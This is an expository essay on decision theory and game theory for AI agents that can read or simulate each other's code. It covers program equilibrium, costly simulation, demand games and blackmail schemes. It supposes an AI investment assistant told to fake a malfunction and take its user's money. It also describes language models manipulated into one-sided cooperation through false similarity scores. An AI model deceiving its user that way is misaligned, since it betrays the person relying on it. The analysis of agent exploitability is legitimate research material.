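Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks to play a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. They alternated between training two networks, each to respond as well as possible to the other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, at least one player ended below −5, and the players generally converged to mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff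 over all 28 was about −2.77. But learning to tell copies from random networks doesn't teach a network to recognise an opponent that has learned to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that their method can produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves.

Language models are easier to mislead. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, from 0% to 100%. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, but never at 100%. If someone told Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini that they were 100% similar, GPT 5.4 mini would presumably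 exploit Gemini.

Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalise this by supposing that if one player switches to another move, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't change. With the payoffs used here, switching from mutual cooperation to defection then earns 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b on average, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. But this formalisation describes what a player believes about her opponent, and the belief may be false. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Someone who controlled the score could therefore get such players to cooperate without cooperating in return.

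### The price of safety

DupocBot is safe from exploitation, but it also defects against harmless opponents whose code is too complicated for it to analyse. Against a version of CooperateBot with such code, it earns 3 and only CooperateBot is worse off. Against an equally complicated version of GroundedFairBot with ε = 0.1, both players do worse than if they had cooperated, because GroundedFairBot simulates DupocBot, finds that it defects and usually defects too. DupocBot then averages 1.2 and GroundedFairBot averages 0.9, although both could have earned 2.

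Critch and colleagues see an advantage in DupocBot's strictness. By rewarding opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, it gives programmers a reason to write readable code. If DupocBot can verify that a program always cooperates with such opponents, it cooperates with that program too. Critch and colleagues leave open the question of when a population containing DupocBots would evolve to the point where every member rewards readable cooperation.

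No program can do best against every opponent, even by being strict with dangerous opponents and lenient with harmless ones. For any program X, as Barasz and colleagues point out, there is a program that defects against the exact text of X and cooperates with everything else. X earns at most 1 against it, whereas any other program that defects earns 3. Duclaux and colleagues include such an opponent, DupocTrollBot, in their collection. It defects against DupocBot, which earns 1, but cooperates with CIMCIC, which earns at least 2, even though DupocBot and CIMCIC make the same moves against all eight programs in the main collection.

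One might object that an opponent shouldn't care about a program's exact text. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot doesn't. It cooperates with a program if Peano arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot:

| Program | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |

To earn more than 1 against TrollBot, a program must cooperate with DefectBot, which means earning 0 against DefectBot instead of 1. No program can do best against both, however much computing power it has. Barasz and colleagues add that this problem is widespread. If two programs of FairBot's general type ever act differently against an opponent of that type, then some program of that type cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So neither of the two does at least as well as the other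 against every opponent.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that opponents like TrollBot would arise naturally. They expect programs that ignore their opponents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that respond sensibly to predictions about those opponents, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot does well against all of these. But they found no formal way to separate reasonable opponents from trolls, so they can't state precisely what PrudentBot is best at. Because an unexploitable program never earns 0, it gets at least 1 against every opponent, including trolls, and no program can guarantee more.

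## Who gains when only one player can simulate the other?

A player who can run her opponent's program for free might as well do it. If each simulation costs money, she has to decide whether to pay for it, and her opponent has to guess whether she will. Kovařík and colleagues built their 2023 model around this choice.

The model starts with an ordinary two-player game and gives player 1 one extra action, "simulate", at a cost c. If she simulates, she learns the exact move b that player 2 is about to make and plays her best reply to it. Her payoff is then

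max over a of u1(a, b) − c,

and player 2 gets whatever that reply gives him. He can't simulate her, and he can't tell whether she has simulated him. The simulation is never wrong. The model also assumes that she always plays a best reply to what she sees, so she can't punish him at her own expense.

### A trust game

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If she trusts Bobble and the assistant cooperates, the investment makes $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction while the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects this and declines, so neither earns anything.

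Now suppose that Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save $7,000 by trusting blindly, and if she always did that, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore randomise. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her from a $100,000 loss when Bobble defects, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when Bobble defects with probability 7/100. If Alice simulates with probability s, Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and averages $150,000 × (1 − s) by defecting,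 so Bobble is indifferent when s = 5/6. Alice averages $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble averages $25,000.

The old outcome also remains possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice would find a cooperative assistant too rarely to recover the $7,000, so she walks out without looking. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls. She doesn't, because the probability of 5/6 comes from Bobble's payoffs, and the price isn't among them. Bobble's behaviour changes instead:

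| Cost of simulating ($1,000s) | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |

At $20,000 Alice's average reaches zero, and above that price she never simulates. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game, as the cost changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium may jump. Bobble would therefore gain by cutting the price from $25,000 to $15,000, if the players moved to the new equilibrium, but would gain nothing from a further cut to $5,000.

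Alice also needs to know that the assistant she simulated is the one she will deal with. Bobble could give her fake code, or change the code after she has tested it.

### The simulated player moves first

Suppose the cost of simulating is negative, meaning that someone pays Alice to do it. Simulating is then her best option, and Bobble knows that she will see its move and reply to it. The result is the same as if Bobble moved first and Alice saw the move, which makes Bobble what game theorists call a Stackelberg leader. Bobble cooperates, and Alice trusts it.

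When simulation is completely free, this outcome is still an equilibrium, but there can be others. For example, if Bobble always defects, Alice walks out whether or not she simulates Bobble.

Who gains from giving the simulated player the first move depends on the game. The table shows four of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, with the simulator's payoff first and the cost left out:

| Game | Without simulation | If the simulator always looks |
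|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Guess the number, from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Joint project | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

Both players gain in the trust game because only Alice's distrust kept them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a wider class of games in which both players do strictly better when player 2 moves first than in any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that if the cost of simulation is positive but low enough, these games gain an equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes simulates player 2, and both players prefer it to every equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that when player 1 has several best replies to a move, they all give player 2 the same payoff.

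In the guessing game, each player picks a number. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the numbers match, and player 1 pays player 2 a dollar if they don't. Only player 1's ignorance of his number protects player 2, so being able to simulate him helps her at his expense. More generally, in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player.

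The commitment game shows that the option can hurt the player who has it:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so without simulation he plays L, and she responds with D and earns 2. If he expects her to simulate him, he plays R instead, because her best response is then U, which gives him 2 and her only 1. She can't avoid this loss by choosing not to simulate, since she gets at most 1 against R. When simulation is free, both the original outcome and this new one are equilibria. If someone pays her to simulate, only the new one is.

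In the joint project game, both players would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. Player 1 invites player 2 to start a business that will earn each of them 100. He will keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If she steals it, she ends up with 200 and he with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If simulation were free, she would read the password and take the money, so he doesn't go ahead. If simulating costs 1, he goes ahead one time in a hundred, which makes her indifferent between simulating him and not.

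In some games where either player can refuse to play, both can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too costly. This happens when player 2 would take advantage of an opponent who never simulated him, but an opponent who always did would take advantage of him.

In games with several equilibria, the effect of simulation also depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. In the Battle of the Sexes, if player 1 always simulates, player 2 picks his favourite option, b, and she follows, which gives her 1. This is worse for her than settling on her own favourite, which gives her 2, but better than both players randomising independently, which gives them 2/3 each on average.

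One-sided simulation does not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under these rules. The simulator's best reply is to defect whatever she sees, so the simulated player gains nothing by cooperating. CopyBot can give its opponent a reason to cooperate because it copies its opponent's simulated move, even when defecting would have a higher payoff.

### Robots that toss coins

In this model Alice learns the exact move, even if Bobble's assistant chooses it at random. But a program might use randomness she can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each move. For example, simulating a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability doesn't help her win.

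This weaker kind of simulation doesn't help in a similar trust game. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulating costs $2,000.

Instead of a robot that always cooperates, Bob could send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns her an average of 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars, which is positive when p exceeds 5/6. She would need p to be at least 85% to recover the $2,000 simulation fee as well, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot. Bob therefore does best to send a robot that cooperates about 83.3% of the time. Trusting that robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she has no reason to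 pay for a simulation. Without one, Bob's robot would defect, so she walks out. The same paper proves that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees the simulator's move before it acts.

It can help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can trust Bob partially, in a way that his robot can't detect. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are then:

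| | Alice walks out | Alice trusts partially | Alice trusts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Robot defects | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

Alice now prefers partial trust if the robot cooperates less than 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Partial trust would cut Bob's profit by more than half, so he doesn't let the robot's cooperation rate fall below that threshold. Fully trusting the 88% robot earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to cover the price of a simulation. In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot most of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

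Unpredictable randomness can also protect privacy. If player 2 in the joint project lets a random number generator choose his password, a simulator who sees only probabilities learns nothing useful. Player 2 can then safely join the business, which he couldn't do if the simulator could foresee the exact password.

In the first version of Alice's game with Bob, Alice is in a weak position because she accepts any robot that leaves her slightly better off than walking out. If she could commit to rejecting every robot that cooperates less than 90% of the time, Bob would have a reason to send a 90% robot, and simulating would be worth the money again.

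### A demand for nine dollars

The same weakness can cost a perfect predictor most of the money in a simple bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can fully simulate her.

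The human doesn't know how the agent works in detail, but she knows that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. So she writes 9 and the agent writes 1. (A demand for 10 would be less safe, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to let her have the money.)

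The human has exploited the agent, even though only the agent can simulate. She knew that its policy is to make the best of whatever she does, and she used that knowledge. The result would be the same if she wrote 9 in front of an ordinary opponent and left the room. As in the commitment game, a player whose choice the other can foresee gets the advantage of moving first.

Soares and Fallenstein use the game to argue that updateless decision theory is incomplete, and credit it to a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev. Wei Dai couldn't find it in that post and recalls being the first to use it against the theory. But Slepnev, writing online as cousin_it (2010), had already listed it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* as an open problem in decision theory called "the stupid winner paradox", without saying who thought of it. Both men had discussed such problems on a private mailing list, so the public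 record doesn't settle who deserves credit. Demand games are much older, and John Nash analysed one in 1953.

### Chicken

A smaller version of the game makes its structure easier to see. Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduced the total to 3, and the choices that matter are then 1 and 2:

| | Other player writes 1 | Other player writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
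| Write 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Write 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Despite the title, this game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If writing 2 counts as defection, the best reply to defection is to cooperate, which pays 1 instead of 0. A player who lets a simulator see that she will defect therefore gets 2, because the simulator cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simulator would defect too, and she would get only 1.

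Commenters pointed out that the game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but they crash if neither swerves. The games differ in that a driver who swerves would like the other to swerve too, whereas a player who writes 1 gets 1 whatever the other player writes. But being able to predict the other player is a disadvantage in both games. One commenter remarked that God would lose at Chicken, because a driver who had resolved not to swerve could count on God to know it.

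The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it forecasts the human's number correctly with probability p and always plays the best reply to its forecast. In the small game, writing 2 earns her 2p on average and writing 1 earns her 1 for certain, so she should write 2 whenever p exceeds 1/2.

A rock on the accelerator would beat any sensible driver at Chicken, even though the rock does no reasoning. In the discussion of cousin_it's list, Vladimir Nesov argued that the bargaining puzzle works the same way. The problem stipulates that the weaker player is a rock with "9" written on it, he said, so naturally the stronger player gets only 1. Wei Dai replied thirteen years later that the weaker player isn't a rock, because she demands 9 as a result of reasoning about her opponent. The difference matters for what the predictor should do, because its policy can affect her demand but couldn't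 change the number on a rock. She wrote 9 because she expected the predictor to give in, and would have written something else if she had expected it to refuse.

### Refusing unfair demands

Suppose the predictor always writes 5, whatever it predicts the human will do. If she knows this, she gets nothing by demanding 9 and does best by writing 5 herself. The predictor then gets 5 instead of 1.

This seems to be what updateless decision theory should recommend, since an agent following it chooses the best policy before taking account of what it observes. But the agent calculates the human's number rather than observing it. In the formal versions of the theory that people had written down, agents ignore their observations when choosing a policy but take the results of their own calculations as settled. Once such an agent has worked out that the human writes 9, it looks for the best reply to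 9. Dai calls the missing property being "logically updateless" and considers it an open question how to achieve it without creating other problems.

Even a predictor that could hold to the policy would need the human to know about it. If she has only heard that it predicts well, she writes 9 anyway, and the predictor gets nothing instead of 1. She can't simulate the predictor, so she would have to learn its policy another way, such as from its reputation or from a part of its code simple enough for her to read.

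Always refusing is also a harsh response to someone who asks for slightly too much. A milder policy is to accept a demand m above 5 with probability just under 5/m. The predictor accepts by writing 10 − m and refuses by writing 5. Since the human receives m with probability just under 5/m, she averages just under 5, which is less than she would get by asking for 5 in the first place:

| Human's demand | Chance that the predictor accepts | Human's average | Predictor's average |
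|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.97 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.96 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 |

This policy reduces the money lost to disagreements about fairness. 5 is an obvious choice only because the two players are in the same position. If one of them had done more of the work to earn the $10, she might sincerely believe she deserved 6. If the predictor always refused that demand, the players would lose the whole $10 over a difference of one dollar. With the milder policy, the deal fails only about one time in six.

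Some opponents will demand 9 whatever the policy is, either because they are like the rock or because they don't know about the policy. Let r be their share of all opponents, and suppose the rest know the policy and respond to it. A predictor that always gives in gets 1 from everyone. One that always refuses a demand of 9 averages 5(1 − r), which is better if r is below 80%. The milder policy averages 0.55r + 5(1 − r), which is better than 1 if r is below about 90%.

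The human needs to know more for the milder policy to work, because she has to know the probabilities. She would learn little from a single past case, since the predictor accepts a demand for 9 more often than not. But she must not be able to foresee the random draw. If she could, she would demand 9 when the predictor was going to accept and 5 when it wasn't, averaging 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.2.

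Both policies also break the rule in Kovařík and colleagues' model that a simulator always plays a best reply. The predictor must be able to write 5 even when it foresees a 9, although writing 1 would earn it more.

### The race to commit first

If the player who commits first wins, both players have a reason to hurry. Suppose each can either write 9 at once or wait to see whether the other has done so. A player who waits and sees a 9 writes 1. If both wait, they settle on 5 each. Let x be the probability that the other player writes 9 at once. Writing 9 at once earns an average of 9(1 − x), and waiting earns x + 5(1 − x), so writing at once is better whenever x is below 80%.

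In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each writes 9 immediately with probability 80%. Both do so in 64% of games and get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, but would get $5 if both waited. This is a commitment race, in which each player tries to commit before the other does. The more often both commit, the less they earn on average.

The milder refusal policy would stop this race. If everyone who waits accepts a 9 only 55% of the time, writing 9 at once earns 4.95(1 − x), while waiting earns 0.55x + 5(1 − x), which is higher for every x. But this works only if the players know about the policy before they decide whether to wait, because someone who writes 9 without looking at her opponent doesn't see that he might refuse.

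A policy of refusal is also a commitment, and nothing in the game gives it priority over a commitment to be greedy. A player who sees that her opponent will refuse a demand for 9 has good reason to ask for 5. By the same logic, a player who sees that his opponent has irrevocably demanded 9 has good reason to accept 1, and the opponent may have made the demand because she expected this. Each can say that the other should have adjusted. The outcome depends on whose commitment the other player learned of while still able to change their own.

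Players therefore have an incentive to commit early, when they know least about each other, which makes their commitments more likely to clash. They may avoid simulating an opponent who could already have committed, since learning of a commitment would put them under pressure to give in. But a player who avoids simulating an opponent can't tell whether that opponent is greedy or would have settled for half.

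## How can a predictor extract money from an agent whose code it has read?

In the 0-to-10 game, the predictor got only $1 because the other player knew how the predictor would respond. A predictor who has read an agent's code and designs the game herself is in a stronger position, because she can search for a message, threat or offer that will make the agent hand over money. Her choice depends on the agent's decision theory. Evidential agents pay when they receive a certain letter, even though it contains no threat, and causal agents buy boxes that are probably empty. Both kinds of agent also give in to a threat that the predictor would never make if she knew the agent would refuse.

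### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours, and it puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. A scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. She is known to be honest, and because she has the agent's source code, she can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message. She drafts one that asks for $100 million and explains her rule for sending it. She sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

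- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent won't pay.

| Agent's policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no message; loses $150 million | message; loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | message; loses $150 million | no message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies and costs the agent $0.6 million on average. An agent that pays loses another $99.6 million on average, which is the researcher's profit.

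An evidential agent pays because it judges each choice by what that choice indicates about whether there is a scandal. Once it has the message, it knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. Paying would therefore mean that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The researcher can foresee that the agent will pay, and so writes to it whenever there is no scandal. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't undo or prevent a scandal.

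The scheme is better known as XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation meaning "exactly one of the two". In the usual version, a homeowner who fears $1,000,000 in termite damage gets a letter asking for $1,000. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the sender didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential decision theorists' standard defence against the charge of acting for the sake of good news doesn't help here. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that self-knowledge removes most correlations between an act and things it doesn't cause. In the smoking lesion case, for example, a smoker who notices her own craving already has the evidence about her lesion, so smoking tells her nothing more. But the message links the scandal to the payment itself, so even an agent that is almost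 certain it will pay must conclude, when it considers refusing, that refusal would mean a scandal. Requiring a choice that still looks best once the agent expects to make it doesn't help either, because paying passes that test. The agent is safe only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, since it then can't work out what paying would indicate.

The scheme needs a very accurate predictor. Suppose the researcher's forecasts are right 99% of the time, whatever the agent would do. Scandals are so rare that most messages reaching an agent who refuses would then be mistakes, sent when there is no scandal. An agent that received one would estimate only a 28% chance of a scandal if it refused. Refusing would cost it about $43 million on average, less than paying would, so it would refuse. With these figures, an evidential agent pays only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%.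 She can reach that accuracy by running the agent's code, but probably not by studying its habits.

### Is the evidential agent judged by the wrong standard?

A defender of paying can object that the average losses in the table include cases in which no message arrives, while the agent knows it has received one. Among agents who receive a message, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so paying is the better choice given what the agent knows.

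In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept that any sensible decision theory comes out best by its own standard. They conclude that the strongest argument against a theory is a case in which its standard looks foolish. They think XOR Blackmail is such a case but prefer one without a predictor.

John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence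 that the coin landed tails. In a version where the light's brightness also differs between rounds, which avoids a dispute about how to treat identical experiences, paying lowers the chance of torture given a red light to about 87%. An evidential agent therefore pays, although the captors torture payers as often as non-payers.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theorists ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich. Isaacs and Levinstein ask evidential decision theorists the same question, since John's dollar buys him only less alarming news. The question is also awkward for them in Evidential Blackmail, where agents who pay suffer as many scandals as agents who refuse and are $99.6 million poorer on average. A defender can consistently answer that only agents who have received the message are relevant to the choice. This explains why the agent pays, but it doesn't prevent the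 loss, because the researcher decides who receives the message.

If the agent learned of the scheme before any message arrived, it would expect to lose $100.2 million and would pay up to $99.6 million to have the researcher's messages blocked. It would also gladly make a binding commitment to refuse.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's second researcher makes a real threat. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to pay her $100 million. She doesn't want to lose her own money, so she releases the virus only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

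Suppose the researcher has released the virus. A causal agent pays because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. An evidential agent also pays, because it already knows that the virus is out, so its choice can't be evidence about whether the virus was released. The researcher foresees that either agent would pay, so she releases the virus.

An agent whose policy is to refuse loses nothing. The researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the agent never has to accept the $150 million loss that refusing would bring. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the agent survives only if he is the kind of person who pays.

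Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is for the agent to choose its policy in advance and follow it whatever it observes. A causal agent would do the same if it started reasoning early enough. If it expected someone to steal its code, it would pay to bind itself to refuse, because that would change what the thief finds.

But it won't bind itself if the researcher already has the code. In Retro Blackmail, she copies the agent's original code, and the agent then has a chance to modify itself before she decides whether to release the virus. The agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what she learns from her copy. If she is going to release the virus anyway, it would rather pay her $100 million than lose $150 million, so it leaves itself able to pay. She predicts this from the original code and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million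 to avoid the modification that would have saved it. Choosing policies by their causal effects therefore doesn't protect the agent here. An updateless agent does modify itself, because it treats the researcher's prediction and its own decision as results of the same procedure.

If the researcher predicts by running the code, a causal agent may have another reason to refuse. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate people's thoughts. Someone choosing between the boxes then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box. The same argument applies to the virus. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, cares only about the real agent's money, and expects its other copy to pay. Refusing costs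 an extra $50 million if it is real, but saves the real agent $100 million if it is simulated, because the researcher then never releases the virus. The agent therefore refuses, but this reasoning doesn't help against a researcher who proves what the code will do without running it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the policy of refusing to pay blackmailers. Suppose a blackmailer who is extremely reliable at predicting people, though not infallible, will keep a ruinous secret of yours for a single payment of $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but he thinks that is no help to you because you are already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. People who pay do better among those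 who have already been threatened, while people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime.

Schwarz also suggests that an agent with different desires can resist extortion without a new decision theory. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent would have to value not giving in at more than $50 million. This defence also works against Retro Blackmail, provided the pride was in the original code.

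### When the threatener predicts badly

If the predictor makes mistakes, an agent that refuses will sometimes have to suffer the damage. Let D be the damage and m the demand. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer threatens an agent who would refuse, and t the chance that she threatens one who would pay. A policy of refusing costs eD on average and a policy of paying costs tm, so refusing is better when

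e/t < m/D.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, m/D is 2/3. If the researcher threatens every agent that would pay, refusing is the better policy even if she also threatens up to two thirds of those that would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands only $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, which lowers the limit to 0.1%. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the agents that would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so a functional decision theorist refuses. The agent refuses even after receiving the threat, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays.

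This weakens Schwarz's example as an objection to functional decision theory. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing a demand for $1 is worthwhile only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. An "extremely reliable" predictor could easily threaten more of them than that, and the theory would then recommend paying, as Schwarz does. Schwarz and the theory still disagree when the predictor's error rate is below that threshold.

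A blackmailer who can't tell the two kinds of agent apart threatens both equally often, so e/t is 1. Refusing is then worse than paying whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. The same is true if the blackmailer has committed to threatening everyone, whatever she predicts.

### The adversarial offer

Causal agents refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail, but a seller can take their money by offering them a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine two boxes that cost $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy:

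| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 75%. Whichever box he buys therefore contains money only 25% of the time, and he averages

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An evidential agent does this calculation and buys nothing. A causal agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the probabilities he gives to the three predictions in the table, in that order. He thinks box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2 and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one is 1/2 or more. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for an expected profit of at least $0.50. After paying, he realises that the box he chose is probably empty.

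The buyer would lose about $25 over a hundred adversarial offers. Losing doesn't teach him to stop, because he already knew how accurate the seller's predictions were. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that uses causal decision theory and repeatedly plays a game of this kind, although it can't win.

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, unlike the researcher in Evidential Blackmail. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box then seems to offer an average profit of $0.05 or more, but the buyer actually loses about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this point to answer the objection that the scheme is impossible to set up. Most people follow predictable patterns even in rock-paper-scissors. Over about 2.2 million rounds, one online program that predicts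 its opponents won 61% more rounds than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

### Can a causal buyer avoid the loss?

If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, he finds $3 at least half the time and averages a profit of at least $0.50. But causal decision theory doesn't require him to toss it, because he values the toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which can't exceed the value of the better one. At most he is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a box, so a program that breaks ties alphabetically will follow the theory and still lose money.

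The seller can also discourage the buyer from tossing a coin. If she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that he will randomise, he may suspect that they are empty and buy nothing, in which case he loses nothing. She does better if she can watch him choose and empty the boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose $1, so he picks a box directly and loses $0.25 on average.

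Other causal decision theorists object that the buyer stops thinking too early. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) explains a procedure of the philosopher James Joyce in which an agent treats its own inclinations as evidence. If the buyer is nearly sure he will buy box 1, box 2 probably contains the money, so he becomes more inclined to buy box 2. That makes box 1 look better. If he adjusts gradually, he ends up evenly divided between the boxes.

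In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks the buyer should stay undecided in this way. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer will resolve his indecision, the box he ends up with contains money half the time, and he makes a profit while the evidential agent makes none. If she can foresee it, as she can with a deterministic program, no choice is stable. If the buyer expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both look full. Schwarz finds it intuitive that the buyer should then buy nothing, but could also accept that rationality doesn't settle what to do. Deliberation therefore protects the buyer only if some part of it is hidden from the seller.

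It also keeps him from seeing what an unpredictable coin would be worth. When he is evenly divided between the boxes, he expects a profit of $0.50 from either one, the same as from tossing the coin. He therefore wouldn't pay a cent for the coin, although it would turn an average loss of $0.25 into an average profit of $0.50. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection with a story about a man whom Death will meet tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, having perfectly predicted where he will go. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that gives him an even chance of survival, but if he is a causal agent, he turns it down. *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory against a similar case by following the man's deliberation to its end, where he seems to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

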